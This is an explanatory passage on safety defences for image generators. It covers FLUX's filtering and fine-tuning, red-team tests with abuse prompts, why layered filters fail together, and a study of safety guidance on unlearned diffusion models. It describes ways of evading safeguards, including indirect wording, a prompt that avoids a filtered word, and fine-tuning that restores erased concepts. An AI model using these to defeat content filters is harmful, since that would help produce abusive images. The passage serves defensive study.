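*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the approach of Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX. The company filters nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, along with known child abuse images. It then fine-tunes its models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in pictures made from text and in edits of pictures that users upload. The licences for its most capable open models also require users to run a filter, but anyone willing to break the licence can skip it. The company released its two smallest FLUX.2 models under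 the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement.

An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models with about 3,800 prompts meant to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Some prompts used indirect wording, hid the request in a harmless context, or combined features that were each acceptable alone. Human judges rated the results. Fine-tuning had reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight generators.

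Those are large improvements on the kinds of prompt that filters tend to miss. But the company commissioned the tests, and its chart compares each model only with the worst one, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. The tests also didn't cover further fine-tuning by users. Black Forest Labs expects its models to be harder than others to retrain for abuse. That may be true, but fine-tuning on unrelated pictures has brought erased concepts back in other generators.

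According to the company, filters in deployment can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. That helps when a business runs the model responsibly, but not when someone runs it at home to make abusive pictures.

### Do the defences add up?

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, and it's tempting to multiply the failure rates. Suppose a screen lets through 5% of attack prompts, and an edited model on its own fails on 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, get past both. The correct calculation, however, uses the edit's failure rate on the prompts that the screen misses:

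combined failure rate = share that passes the screen × edit's failure rate on those prompts

If the edit fails on 60% of the prompts that pass, the result is 5% × 60%, or 3%, six times as high. Each defence looks exactly as good as before when tested alone. With 1,000 attack prompts, the two cases are:

| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Screen blocks, edit would also have worked | 855 | 880 |
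| Screen blocks, edit would have failed | 95 | 70 |
| Screen misses, edit works | 45 | 20 |
| Both fail | 5 | 30 |

In both columns, the screen misses 50 prompts and the edit fails on 100. From those totals alone, a developer can conclude only that between 0% and 5% of prompts get past both defences. The difference between a combined rate of 0.5% and one of 3% matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 39% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher rate.

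The two defences fail on some of the same prompts when both depend on the same feature, such as the prompt's wording. The steeple prompt, which avoids the word "church", can get past both a word-based screen and an edit aimed at that word. A text-dependent edit therefore adds less to a text filter than its own test results suggest. An edit aimed at the appearance of a church should fail on different prompts, but confirming this requires testing the two defences together.

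The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check of whether the four filters fail independently, because it also tests them in combination. For terrifying content, 85.2% of prompts produced a forbidden picture without a filter. If the filters failed independently, their separate results imply that the combination would have cut this to about 2%. The actual figure was 18.2%, hardly better than the 22.1% for the keyword list alone. Perhaps all four filters missed the same mildly frightening pictures, or the judge was too strict about them. The check is only rough because, for weapons, the combination did worse than the text classifier by itself, which shouldn't happen if the combination blocks everything that any of its parts would block.

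Other pairs look more complementary. Circuit breaking and Llama Guard did well against different attacks in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Circuit breaking also made up for some weaknesses of pretraining data filtering.

### When guidance meets an edited model

Two defences can also interfere with each other. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) added Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE to generators already edited with DUO, an unlearning method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. A setting called β controls how close the edited model stays to the original, and lower values allow a stronger edit.

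The researchers used 95 attack prompts for nudity and 150 prompts from I2P for violence. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier labelled safe. "Words" means guidance with the usual list of unwanted terms, and "learned" means guidance with the researchers' replacement for it.

| Content and β | Edit alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, words | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, learned |
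|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 98.9 |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 96.8 |
| Nudity, 1000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 98.9 | 68.4 | 95.8 |
| Nudity, 2000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
| Violence, 1000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 2000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 57.3 | 83.3 |

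For nudity, ordinary guidance added little and sometimes did harm. At a β of 1000, Safe Latent Diffusion made no difference. At a β of 500, SAFREE lowered the share of safe pictures from 92.6% to 84.2%, a difference of eight of the 95 prompts. For violence, both methods helped a good deal when the edit was weak. The paper calls this improvement marginal, but its assessment also took into account how much the pictures changed.

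Shin and colleagues explain that the conflict arises because an unlearned model no longer responds to the unwanted words, and Safe Latent Diffusion needs that response to calculate which way to steer. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, an ordinary model predicts 0.2 with a blank prompt and 0.6 with "church". The difference of 0.4 points towards a church, and guidance subtracts some of it. If an edit lowers the prediction for "church" to 0.2, the difference is zero and guidance has nothing to subtract. But if the edit didn't affect the steeple prompt, that prompt still gives 0.6, and the model draws the church.

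This explanation also fits the violence results, where guidance helped most with the weakest edit. It accounts less well for SAFREE's failures, because SAFREE changes the prompt's embeddings before they reach the denoising network. Perhaps the words on SAFREE's list no longer resemble the prompts that still work.

The proposed fix uses an attack, Concept Inversion, as a defence. Pham and colleagues used this method to bring back erased concepts by learning an embedding that makes the edited model draw the forbidden content. Shin and colleagues replace the list of words with this embedding, so that guidance again has something to steer away from. In the church example, an embedding that produces a prediction of 0.6 restores the difference of 0.4. Learning the embedding took 77 pictures for nudity and 150 for violence, and about 15 minutes per model on one graphics card.

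Adding the learned embedding improved on the edit alone in all 16 combinations in the table. With Safe Latent Diffusion at a β of 1000, it raised the share of safe pictures for nudity from 71.6% to 98.9%. An embedding learned on the model with a β of 500 also worked on the other three models, where 90.5% to 100% of pictures were safe.

Combining the defences also changed the pictures more. Shin and colleagues scored each picture's similarity to the unedited model's, with 1 meaning identical. At the same β of 1000, the similarity score for nudity fell from 0.77 with the edit alone to 0.63 with Safe Latent Diffusion and the learned embedding added. Part of that drop comes from the removal of nudity.

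Instead of combining defences, a developer could edit the model more strongly. For nudity, the edit alone at a β of 500 gave 92.6% safe pictures and a similarity of 0.70. Combining a weaker edit, at a β of 2000, with Safe Latent Diffusion and the learned embedding was hardly any better, at 93.7% and 0.71. For violence, the combination had a clearer advantage, with 76.0% safe pictures and a similarity of 0.79, compared with 75.3% and 0.63 for the stronger edit.

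The study covers only one unlearning method and didn't adapt its prompts to the combined defence. Other pairs of defences may not conflict. SafeGen, for example, trains with blank text, so it leaves the unwanted words' effect on the network largely unchanged. In one test in the SafeGen paper, it removed more nudity with Safe Latent Diffusion than without it.

The fix also depends on the edit being incomplete. If the edit had destroyed the model's ability to draw the content, there would be no embedding to learn and no need for guidance. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the guidance and the learned embedding.
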